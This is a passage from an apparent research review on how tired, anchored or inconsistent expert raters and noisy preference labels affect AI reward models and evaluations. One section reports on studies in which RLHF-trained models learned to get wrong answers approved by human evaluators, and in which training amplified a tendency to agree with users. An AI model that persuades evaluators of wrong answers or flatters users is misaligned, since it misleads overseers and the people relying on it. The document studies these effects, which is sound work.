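The sentence format raised agreement on correctness but cut agreement on relevance by more than half. That makes sense, because a physician can often check a fact within one sentence but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether the sentence is relevant. Agreement on risks depends on how the ratings are scored. It was 0.43 with the three-point ratings used in the table, but fell to 0.27, about the same as for whole answers, when the team gave each answer a single yes or no for whether any sentence mentioned a risk.

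Even the gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks. The team used Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance, although the physicians called almost everything correct. In the sentence format, the average correctness scores were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for doctors. If those scores are the shares of answers judged free of errors, physicians who marked answers "correct" at random at those rates would agree on about 94% of them. The team's kappa of 0.88 for yes-or-no judgments of correctness also implies 94% agreement. The physicians may have read carefully, but one who clicked "correct" on every sentence would have agreed with the others about as often.

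The physicians' self-consistency on correctness, however, fell from 97% to 86%. But each physician re-rated only six answers, too few to show that the sentence format made them less consistent.

The format also changed the correctness score of answers written by doctors, from 0.78 when rated whole to 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. The team suspects that raters had marked the whole answers down for being short, and that judging one sentence at a time removed this bias. Another possible explanation is that the sentence format hides omissions. In the earlier example of the baby's cough, every sentence of the longer answer could be true, so a physician checking them one by one would mark nothing wrong, even though the answer never mentions laboured breathing.

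Rating each sentence took physicians nearly twice as long as rating whole answers (460 seconds per answer, compared with 239). In a survey with seven-point scales, they rated effort at 4.8 for the sentence format and 4.0 for whole answers, and mental demand at 4.5 and 4.0. However, they reported less frustration with the sentence format (1.5, compared with 2.5) and felt slightly more successful. With only six respondents, these differences are tentative, and they don't suggest that the sentence format reduces fatigue.

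To save time, the team suggests having physicians rate only three sentences per answer, because scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six. However, the three sentences are among the six, and this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated.

### Scores or choices

Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because they expect people to be more reliable at choosing between two replies than at grading one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this expectation on 720 conversations from a public preference dataset, each with two possible replies. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, and two of them judged each conversation. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, chose the better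 reply and said how much better it was.

Neither format produced clearly higher agreement. Kappa for numerical scores was 0.48 with single ratings and 0.43 with comparisons. Kappa for which reply was better was 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from single ratings and 0.40 when raters chose directly.

The format changed which conversations people disagreed about. Only about a quarter of the conversations that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other, compared with roughly 11 to 15% expected by chance. A person's scores and direct choices favoured the same reply only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. Two different people making direct choices agreed 59% of the time.

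Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. But no rater repeated a task in the same format, so occasion noise could have produced much of this pattern, as it seems to have done when pathologists reread their slides.

A larger experiment with lawyers seems to favour comparisons much more strongly. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge model-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a clause or analysing a court filing. The team prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality. The lawyers alternated between scoring documents against a detailed rubric written by legal experts on one task and choosing the better of two documents on the next.

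| | Rubric scores | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the intended better document won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The difference between 0.15 and 0.91 is much larger than the gap between individual judgments because pooling judgments magnifies a small advantage. The lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each choice is independently right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 choices is right about 93% of the time.

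The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote some of the worse ones to reverse the difference in length and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If that share holds for all the comparisons, the lawyers would have picked the better document about 56% of the time without help from length, close to the rubric's 54%. Length may have helped the rubric scores too, and in legal work a longer document can be better because it covers more exceptions. But, as with the spine cases, picking the longer text by default would produce the same pattern.

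The time saved may also reflect less careful reading. In three choices of 1.9 minutes each, a lawyer reading 240 words a minute could read about 460 words of each of the three documents in a task, and would have had to skim a long memo. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the saving may come from shortcuts such as favouring longer documents. They did not test whether lawyers in either format became less accurate as they went on, so the faster judgments could reflect either less fatigue or less reading.

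The long rubrics often failed to separate documents of different quality. When the team compared the points that such documents earned on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The team had varied qualities such as depth, precision and willingness to take a position, but the rubrics mostly checked for particular contents. A rubric written around those qualities might have done better. Even GPT-5.4, which the team used to check that the levels were distinguishable, preferred "excellent" documents to "good" ones only 69% of the time. So although the experiment shows which format better recovered a particular set of prompts, it doesn't show which one better detects bad legal advice.

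### Suggested labels

Having a model fill in labels for specialists to correct can save them effort, but it risks anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see. Raters who are shown a suggested label may only check it for obvious errors, without looking for the reasons they would need to choose a label themselves.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 online workers on how seeing GPT-4's labels affects the labels people choose. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines with themes such as mistrust or wanting to avoid the virus. Five people labelled each quote in each condition. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels, and all five chose 8%. When workers saw GPT-4's labels, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of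 them, depending on how the screen presented them, and all five chose between 28% and 38%.

A developer who looked only at agreement would have seen a large improvement. GPT-4 would also have looked better, because its score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its labels had not changed. The suggestions also changed the content of the human labels. Workers labeled data as the reason for someone's vaccine decision in 4 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them.

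The researchers had mixed in known-answer questions, on which almost everyone in an earlier trial had agreed, but these did not reveal the problem. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between conditions. Workers who defer to a model can pass such clear questions, as can physicians who take their ratings from a chatbot.

GPT-4's suggestions also slowed workers down, from 54 seconds per item without help to between 66 and 79 seconds, partly because workers also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. But they reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might resist suggestions better than online workers do.

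#### Clinicians with filled-in labels

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, tested 18 people with medical training (14 senior medical students and four recent graduates). The task was to find every medical term in doctors' notes and match it to one of over 400,000 standard concepts. Participants spent about eight hours on it in two stages.

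In the first stage, some clinicians saw a list of ten possible concepts after highlighting a term. The list cut the median time to choose a concept from six seconds to three. Clinicians with the list also labelled more terms, 375 on average against 337 without it. Levy and colleagues suggest that the lists reduced fatigue, but they inferred this from the extra labels and did not measure fatigue. The clinicians may have labelled more terms only because each one took less time. Comparing each person's first and last notes, with and without lists, would be a better test of fatigue.

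The clinicians usually noticed when a list was useless and searched for the right concept themselves. They did worse when the researchers removed the right concept from lists that would normally have included it, finding and correctly labelling 53% of those terms, compared with 76% for clinicians in the other groups. Many chose a similar concept instead, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram.

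In the second stage, the software also highlighted and labelled many terms in advance. The typical clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten people accepted the concept "persistence", which in the database means mental perseverance. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%, and those who accepted the most wrong labels were not the least skilled. Flagging low-confidence suggestions made no noticeable difference.

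Omissions were a bigger problem than copied errors. Clinicians with filled-in labels found 58% of the harder terms that the software had not highlighted, while clinicians without filled-in labels found 74%. All of them believed that the suggestions had made these terms easier to find. A physician reviewing a model's list of faults in an answer could likewise miss an unlisted fault and still be confident in the check.

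The filled-in labels saved clinicians less than a second per suggestion on average. Clinicians saved around two seconds when both the highlighting and the label were right, which happened about four times in five, but lost around five seconds when the label was wrong.

Other projects report mixed time savings. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model's suggestions sped up the labelling of court opinions. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found that suggestions saved only a little time for people labelling the roles that words play in sentences. They accepted 6.6% of the suggestions unchanged and discarded 19.7%. Suggestions save less time the more a rater has to correct them, but a rater who corrects nothing adds no information.

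### Following wrong advice

Experienced specialists copy wrong suggestions too, though less often than beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. All ten suggestions in a training set were right, but 12 of the suggestions for the next 40 mammograms were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without help from an AI that raised some false alarms.

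| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans called unremarkable: no AI | Scans called unremarkable: false alarm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

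The mammogram figures probably overstate the effect. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the team did not compare the results with unaided reading, so some of the gap could come from harder cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the AI was simulated, with a high error rate, and that the experiment began by establishing the system's credibility. The brain scan experiment does include unaided readings and suggests that experience can protect people completely, but that result comes from 30 readings by very experienced readers.

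False reassurance from an AI can be as harmful as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that they were searching less, as rational inattention predicts, and not just changing their minds about what they had seen.

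Wrong advice can also change a decision without changing the judgment that the decision should be based on. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong risk estimates while reading breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A rater could similarly mark every rubric item correctly and then let a model's verdict sway the overall score.

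Advice still helps when it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays improved by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and lost 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Students gained about as much from correct feedback but lost 9.6 points when it was wrong. By the overall figures, feedback improves accuracy on balance if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. This favours showing advice in a clinic, where the aim is the best decision for the patient. But a developer who wants to find out where a model goes wrong loses the most useful cases when specialists copy the model's errors.

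### The expert's own judgment first

Hiding the model's suggestion until the expert has recorded a judgment is a simple precaution, and the dermatology experiment described earlier supports it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the predictions and could revise.

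The software gave each finding a confidence score and put a red flag on those that scored at least 60%. Findings just above and just below 60% should be nearly equally likely to be real, so a jump at that point in how often radiologists reported them shows that the flag influenced them. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI first and 11 points for those who saw it second.

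Seeing the AI first also raised agreement between radiologists, from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.55, but it hardly changed accuracy, which was 91% against 90%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since only about 7% of the possible findings were present and someone who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time. The radiologists agreed more because they shared the AI's mistakes as well as its correct readings. On findings where radiologists normally agree, those who saw the AI first were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

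Anchoring was weakest for findings that needed urgent care, where radiologists in the two groups accepted flags at almost the same rate, 67% and 65%. For other findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the critical findings. This is mildly reassuring for safety ratings, provided that raters take dangerous answers as seriously as veterinary radiologists take urgent findings.

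Recording a judgment first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. However, individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The experiment did not measure fatigue.

The drawback of having people judge first is that they rarely change their minds afterwards. The radiologists who went first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate. They also rated the AI as less useful. Of the 70 changes, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had not reported, so some of the corrections they didn't make would have been valuable.

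A developer can keep some of the benefits of both by storing a specialist's first judgment separately from the one revised after seeing a model's output. The first shows how far specialists agree without help, and the second can catch oversights. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that hid the model's output until raters had answered. The model then found several examples that the raters had overlooked. One was a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which they should have counted as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

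The reason for a revision also matters. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons after reassessing mammograms with AI output. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Asking raters to point to the sentence that changed their mind would help separate these cases.

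Asking for a judgment before showing a model's answer protects the data only if raters put effort into that judgment. Physicians who know that the answer will appear on the next screen have less reason to read closely, especially late in the evening. They could enter a default label, wait for the suggestion and then correct whatever looks wrong. Comparing the first-judgment reading times of raters who do and don't expect a suggestion would show whether this happens.

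## What inconsistent labels do to the models trained on them

Training data mixes slips, default labels and honest disagreements, and a model learns from all of them. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors tend to be in the same direction. Researchers have studied both factors by training a separate model on each expert's labels and by deliberately reversing a known share of labels.

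### Eleven consultants, eleven classifiers

The clearest clinical example is *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023). Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated the same 60 patient records from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), based on six readings such as heart rate and drug doses. Their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.38). The team trained a separate classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on each consultant's labels, then ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half of these records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died.

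The classifiers agreed with one another even less than the consultants had. The average kappa between pairs of classifiers was 0.26, with a range from about zero to 0.48. They agreed slightly more about patients who died (0.28) than about those who went home or to another ward (0.21).

The consultants' labelling habits carried over into the models. One consultant gave an E to six of the 60 patients and another to one. Their classifiers gave an E to 11.2% and 1.5% of the Bern records, respectively. Even if every E was correct, the first classifier recognised at most 22% of the deaths and the second at most 3%. However, 60 records are very few to train on, so some of the disagreement between classifiers would probably have appeared even with more consistent labels.

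The team then compared two ways of combining the consultants' labels. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was right on 25% of the Bern records. A classifier trained only on the votes of the most "learnable" consultants, those whose ratings a model could reproduce well, was right on 44%. Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

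The scoring makes this advice less convincing. Only an A counted as right for a survivor and only an E for a death, so a model that always answered A would have scored 50%. When 11 people place a patient at different points on a scale, their vote will often land in the middle, where every answer counted as wrong. The team also tried a more lenient scoring on five hours of readings per patient, counting an average rating of C or better as a prediction of survival. The selected consultants' model then did only slightly better than the full vote. Across the 11 consultants, higher learnability correlated with better predictions when this five-hour test was scored strictly (0.64) and with worse predictions when it was scored leniently (−0.51).

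Judging labels by how easily a model learns them is also a poor safeguard against rater fatigue, because a model can easily reproduce the default labels that tired raters may fall back on. The study did not measure fatigue, and no consultant rated the same patient twice.

### Flipping a known share of labels

The simplest error in preference data is a flip, in which the rater marks the worse answer as better. A physician who clicks at random on one pair in five will flip about one label in ten.

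Randomly flipped labels make a reward model less confident long before they reverse which answer it scores higher. If careful raters would choose an answer with probability *p*, and a share ε of all labels then flips at random, the answer wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. Fresh physicians chose the better of the two cough answers 88% of the time, and flipping 30% of their labels would reduce that to 65%. The better answer would still win most comparisons, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, but the score gap that a reward model learns would shrink from 2 to about 0.6.

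In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found this pattern in four public preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predictions drifted towards 50–50 without reversing. Keeping only 79% can leave a model little better than guessing, which gets half of all pairs right. For example, a reward model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55%.

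A reward model can also change in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, and trained two small reward models on them. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the model ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from one trained on the original labels. The reversals that corrected errors nearly offset those that introduced them, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have noticed little. The average score gap between the better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

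To test how flipped labels affect a chatbot's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and took the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored these picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% flips they were no better than random. Yet the scores the faulty reward models gave their own picks kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

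Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the trained model. They trained models to summarise posts and hold conversations, and recorded each model's win rate, the share of prompts on which its answer beat the starting model's. Below 30% wrong labels, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% wrong labels, training improved the models overall.

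Most of this curve arises because, when two answers are close in quality, the information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. To learn as much as from clean labels, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are flipped, 2.8 times at 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

The labels in these experiments already contained many errors before any were flipped. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If so, flipping 30% of the labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to about 46%, which is on the steep part of the curve. The estimate probably counts some differences of taste as errors, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the raters on only 63% of pairs.

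Noisy labels harm some skills more than others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 on safety in one benchmark at every noise level short of completely random labels, while their scores on reasoning and difficult conversations fell further. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal. That may be true for obviously harmful requests, but a fluent medical answer that omits one warning sign probably has more in common with the difficult conversations.

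### When mistakes follow a pattern

Random labeling errors do less harm than shared biases because most labels still favor the right answer. When raters share a bias, such as the preference for longer answers described earlier, most labels on one kind of pair can be wrong even if the overall error rate is low.

Wu flipped 30% of a reward model's training labels in two ways. Flipping the labels on the pairs with the widest score gaps preserved most of what the reward model had learned, but flipping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Tired raters are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but they would still get many of them right, so flipping all of them is a worst case. Gao and colleagues, however, found that at the same overall error rate, errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as random ones. But their simulated raters never did worse than chance on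 a close pair, so the labels still favored the better answer overall.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, went further by using features such as length and predictability to choose which pairs to flip, so that certain kinds of pair always had the wrong label. The table shows results for a small language model trained on conversations in which the better answer was usually much better than the other. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the win rate again compares the trained model with the starting model.

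| Labels flipped | Standard training: accuracy | Standard training: win rate | Training that estimates flips: accuracy | Training that estimates flips: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 99.0% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

When Xu and colleagues flipped 10% of labels in a pattern, standard training produced a model that lost to the model it started from about two times in three, although it still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. The effect depended heavily on the data. On a second dataset, flipping 10% of labels lowered the win rate from 67% to 60%, and flipping 40% left it at 64%. They did not test random flips for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the pattern.

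#### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Real raters' mistakes also follow patterns. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or long. It also cites a study in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

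Training can turn a slight bias into a strong one, because the chatbot can produce much more of whatever earns a bonus. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 50 words. The bonus hardly matters between two recorded answers that differ by 50 words, but a chatbot that learns to add 500 words gains a full point, which could outweigh the penalty for omitting a warning. Randomly flipped labels give the chatbot no such feature to exploit. Wu also cites a 2026 analysis by Shapira and others, which found that training can amplify a model's tendency to agree with users when the preference data contain this kind of bias.

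Even random flips may strengthen an existing bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. This may be because length is easy to learn, so a model still picks it up when noise obscures subtler signs of quality.

The radiology experiments suggested that a physician rating in the evening might get about three more pairs in 100 wrong. A developer with plenty of data would barely notice those errors if they were random, but if they were mostly votes for the longer answer, they could change the majority choice on pairs where the vote was close.

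### Wrong answers that sound right

The best-known warning about this kind of training comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

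| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest automated tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. They did not put in less effort after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those it wrote before training.

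The study's time limit applied only to the people who tested the models. None of the three training rewards came from those evaluators, and the study did not compare feedback from rushed and unhurried people, so it is not evidence about training on rushed feedback.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the question task, the reward model never saw the passage that the questions were about. The model in training usually saw too little of the passage to work out the answer, so persuasion was the main way to earn a reward. When the reviewers fixed these problems in one experiment and switched to a newer model, training made the answers more accurate, but they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Wen's team replied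 that withholding the passage imitated judges who have no time to check a long text.

The result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training with attentive raters, but better evidence about what happens when the judge has not read the source. A physician who rates a summary of a patient's history without reading the history is in much the same position, and can reward the summary only for sounding right.

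None of these teams measured fatigue in the people whose labels they used, and none traced harmful model behaviour to tired experts. *RLTHF* (2025) attributes errors in two public datasets partly to labellers' heavy workload, but does not measure that workload or link it to particular errors.

### Training methods that allow for mistakes

If a developer knows that a share ε of labels flipped at random, a corrected training formula can remove the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation, in which the loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce:

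corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts what the flipped labels contribute on average. The correction doesn't restore lost information, and the formula breaks down as ε approaches 50% because the denominator approaches zero. The guide suggests that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real data, well below the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF.

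Assuming a single flip rate is wrong when errors cluster. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, this correction raised accuracy from 93.5% to 96.7% when 10% of labels were flipped, but it made almost no difference at 30% and did slightly worse than standard training at 40%. Its win rates were better than standard training's, at 54% or more for every flip rate tested.

Xu and colleagues' own method, shown in the last two columns of the table, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair and reverses labels that look more likely wrong than right. It worked very well on flips that they generated with the same kind of formula the method uses to detect them. They made the test harder by giving the method only the answers' lengths, although other features also influenced the flips. Their proof that training recovers the right preferences assumes accurate flip estimates, and their proof that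 the estimates improve quickly assumes that the model's preferences are already right. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold with real raters. As Xing's work on attention showed, one can't tell from choices alone whether raters pick long answers because those answers are better or because they are easier to approve.

Detecting individual mistakes is also hard. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that assigned an average flip probability of 0.47 to labels that the researchers had flipped and 0.20 to the rest. Since they had flipped only a fifth of the labels, more than 60% of the total flip probability fell on labels they had not flipped. Some of those may already have been wrong, because an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the original labels in a separate sample.

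Reversing suspect labels can still improve a model. In two datasets, *RLTHF* reversed the 20% to 25% of human labels that a model disagreed with, and training on the altered labels gave better results. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reversing the 20% of labels with the lowest estimated preference strength improved a reward model. Discarding data is more cautious. Gao and colleagues discarded pairs whose answers were too close to call, which helped when errors were concentrated on those pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random. Their filter also relied on the reward model that defined the right answers, which no developer has in practice.

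All of these methods carry a particular risk when the raters are specialists. Developers hire physicians to notice what a model misses, but if only one physician marks down a fluent answer for omitting laboured breathing, that label looks the same as a misclick. An automatic correction could then reverse one of the most valuable labels in the set. The public datasets used in these experiments test this risk poorly because they were not built around specialists' knowledge.

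### Why small expert sets have less protection

Random labeling errors do less harm when the dataset is large. By the arithmetic above, 160,000 comparisons with 30% random flips hold about as much information on close pairs as 26,000 clean ones. Shen and colleagues found that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by less than 5% on average, even in the dataset that benefited most, so a developer with that much data would lose little accuracy. At the same error rate, a specialist set of 1,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about 160 clean ones, and those may cover dozens of medical conditions.

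A small set of relevant data can be more useful than a larger general collection. In Shen and colleagues' tests, 10,000 pairs from a dataset about safety produced better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. But if only one pair in a set concerns breathing problems in infants, no other label can offset a mistake in labeling it.

### Scores on tests

Wrong labels in a test's answer key lower the scores of good models and narrow the differences between them. If 10% of the answers in a yes-or-no key are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 90%. Two models that are truly right 95% and 90% of the time score 86% and 82%, so a five-point lead shrinks to four. To detect the difference as reliably as with a clean key, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many items, the same factor as in training.

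In the French citation test, Floro and colleagues compared several classifiers. The five best scored between 72% and 74%, and even a simple method based on word counts reached 71%. The two-point gap among the top five corresponds to about 20 pairs, while the third expert alone settled the labels of the 339 disputed pairs. The models' false alarms clustered on those disputed pairs, so a different third expert could have changed every score and possibly the ranking.

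Disagreement between physicians also limits an automated grader's measured accuracy. When two physicians split on a case, a grader that gives one verdict can match only one of them. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, so no grader could agree with more than about 89% of their individual labels.

A bias that the raters share distorts the comparison in a different way. Suppose that in 10% of cases, the physicians who wrote the answer key passed a fluent answer that was missing a warning. A grader that catches every missing warning would score 90%, while one that has learned to overlook the same omissions would score 100%. A developer choosing between them by score would pick the second and use it to check the next model.

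## Tests of repeat ratings, adjudication and other ways to combine judgments

Once labels are collected, a developer has no reliable formula for telling a careless label from a correct label that only one expert gave. The developer can prevent some of this confusion by changing who rates which answers, how many people rate each answer and how their judgments are combined. The best evidence for these changes comes from studies of medical images and recordings. None of the studies below measured fatigue in real raters.

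### Hidden repeats

When raters unknowingly judge some items a second time, the share of labels that change is a direct measure of occasion noise. Repeats work best when enough days have passed for raters to forget their first answers. Borgohain and Mariathas call this the most important next test for HealthBench.

Repeating 5% of HealthBench's 60,896 judgments would add 3,045 ratings, or about 16 for each of the 186 physicians. At two minutes each, they would take about 100 hours of physicians' time.

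For that price, the developer would learn how much of the disagreement between physicians comes from inconsistency in each physician's own labels. Two physicians who judge the same case disagree about 22% of the time. If Borgohain and Mariathas's rough guess about occasion noise is right, physicians would reverse 6 to 12% of their own labels on a second look. If they were as inconsistent as the pathologists who reread breast biopsies, they would reverse 15 to 18%. With 3,045 repeat ratings, the margin of error would be a little over one percentage point, small enough to tell these possibilities apart. The developer could also use the result to decide whether to hire more raters. Extra raters average out inconsistency, but if physicians hold lasting differences of opinion, adding raters only measures the split more precisely.

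The same repeat ratings are too few to measure any one physician's consistency well. A physician who reverses 12% of labels in the long run would usually reverse between zero and four of 16, so the developer couldn't fairly dismiss anyone on that evidence.

To look for fatigue, the developer could show half of the repeats early in a session and half late. If raters made three more errors per 100 late in the evening, roughly what the radiology experiments suggest, the reversal rate would rise from 12% to just under 15%. The developer would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting that rise with a 5% repeat rate, but about an 85% chance with a 10% rate.

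Hidden repeats measure noise without removing it, and they miss raters who always give a default label.

### Second readers and adjudication

The usual way to correct errors is to have two experts label each item and send disagreements to a third. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The first two will both be right on 64% of items, disagree on 32% and both be wrong on 4%. With a third expert deciding the disagreements, about 90% of the final labels are right. This is as accurate as a majority vote of three, but takes an average of 2.3 readings per item instead of 3.

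The third physician never sees the 4% of cases that both raters get wrong, because the raters agree on them. If tired raters fall back on the same default label, they will make more of these shared errors and disagree less often, so the developer will see fewer problems as the labels get worse.

Discussion takes far more time than a third opinion. HealthBench physicians disagreed on about 6,640 cases. At two minutes per judgment, the original labelling would have taken about 2,030 hours, and a third physician could decide all the disputed cases in about 220. If three physicians discussed each disputed case for five minutes, they would spend about 1,660 hours combined.

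#### Which disputes discussion resolves

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied discussion among experts who read sleep recordings. These experts assign each short segment of a night's brain waves and other signals to one of five stages, such as wakefulness or dreaming sleep. In earlier research, two experts typically agreed on about 83% of segments. The team had 36 experts review 4,543 cases on a website. The experts took turns over several rounds, did not know who the others were, and gave reasons that referred to the official scoring rules.

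The team hid the experts' identities because, when three sleep technologists first met in person, they sometimes joked about one another's grading style and sometimes deferred to whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. In the 106 minutes of recorded discussion, some disputes ended without argument once the technologists adjusted the display. Settling one segment could also settle several that followed it.

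In the main study, the experts' backgrounds, the data, how the experts displayed it and the clarity of the rules all helped explain which segments they disputed and which disputes discussion resolved. Each factor affected the two outcomes differently, so a common source of disputes does not necessarily produce ones that are hard to resolve. The display example suggests that discussion works well when people have been looking at different evidence. Discussion seems less likely to reconcile the three psychiatrists, who had read the same answers and wanted different things from them.

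Discussion sometimes changed measurements that doctors use to choose a treatment. The new labels weren't necessarily better, though, and no biopsy can confirm a sleep stage. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study of eye photographs in which group discussion detected more disease than a majority vote. They also cite a study in which a computer pooled several doctors' independent opinions and did better than individual doctors. The second study did not test discussion, so it doesn't show whether discussion adds enough to justify the hours it takes.

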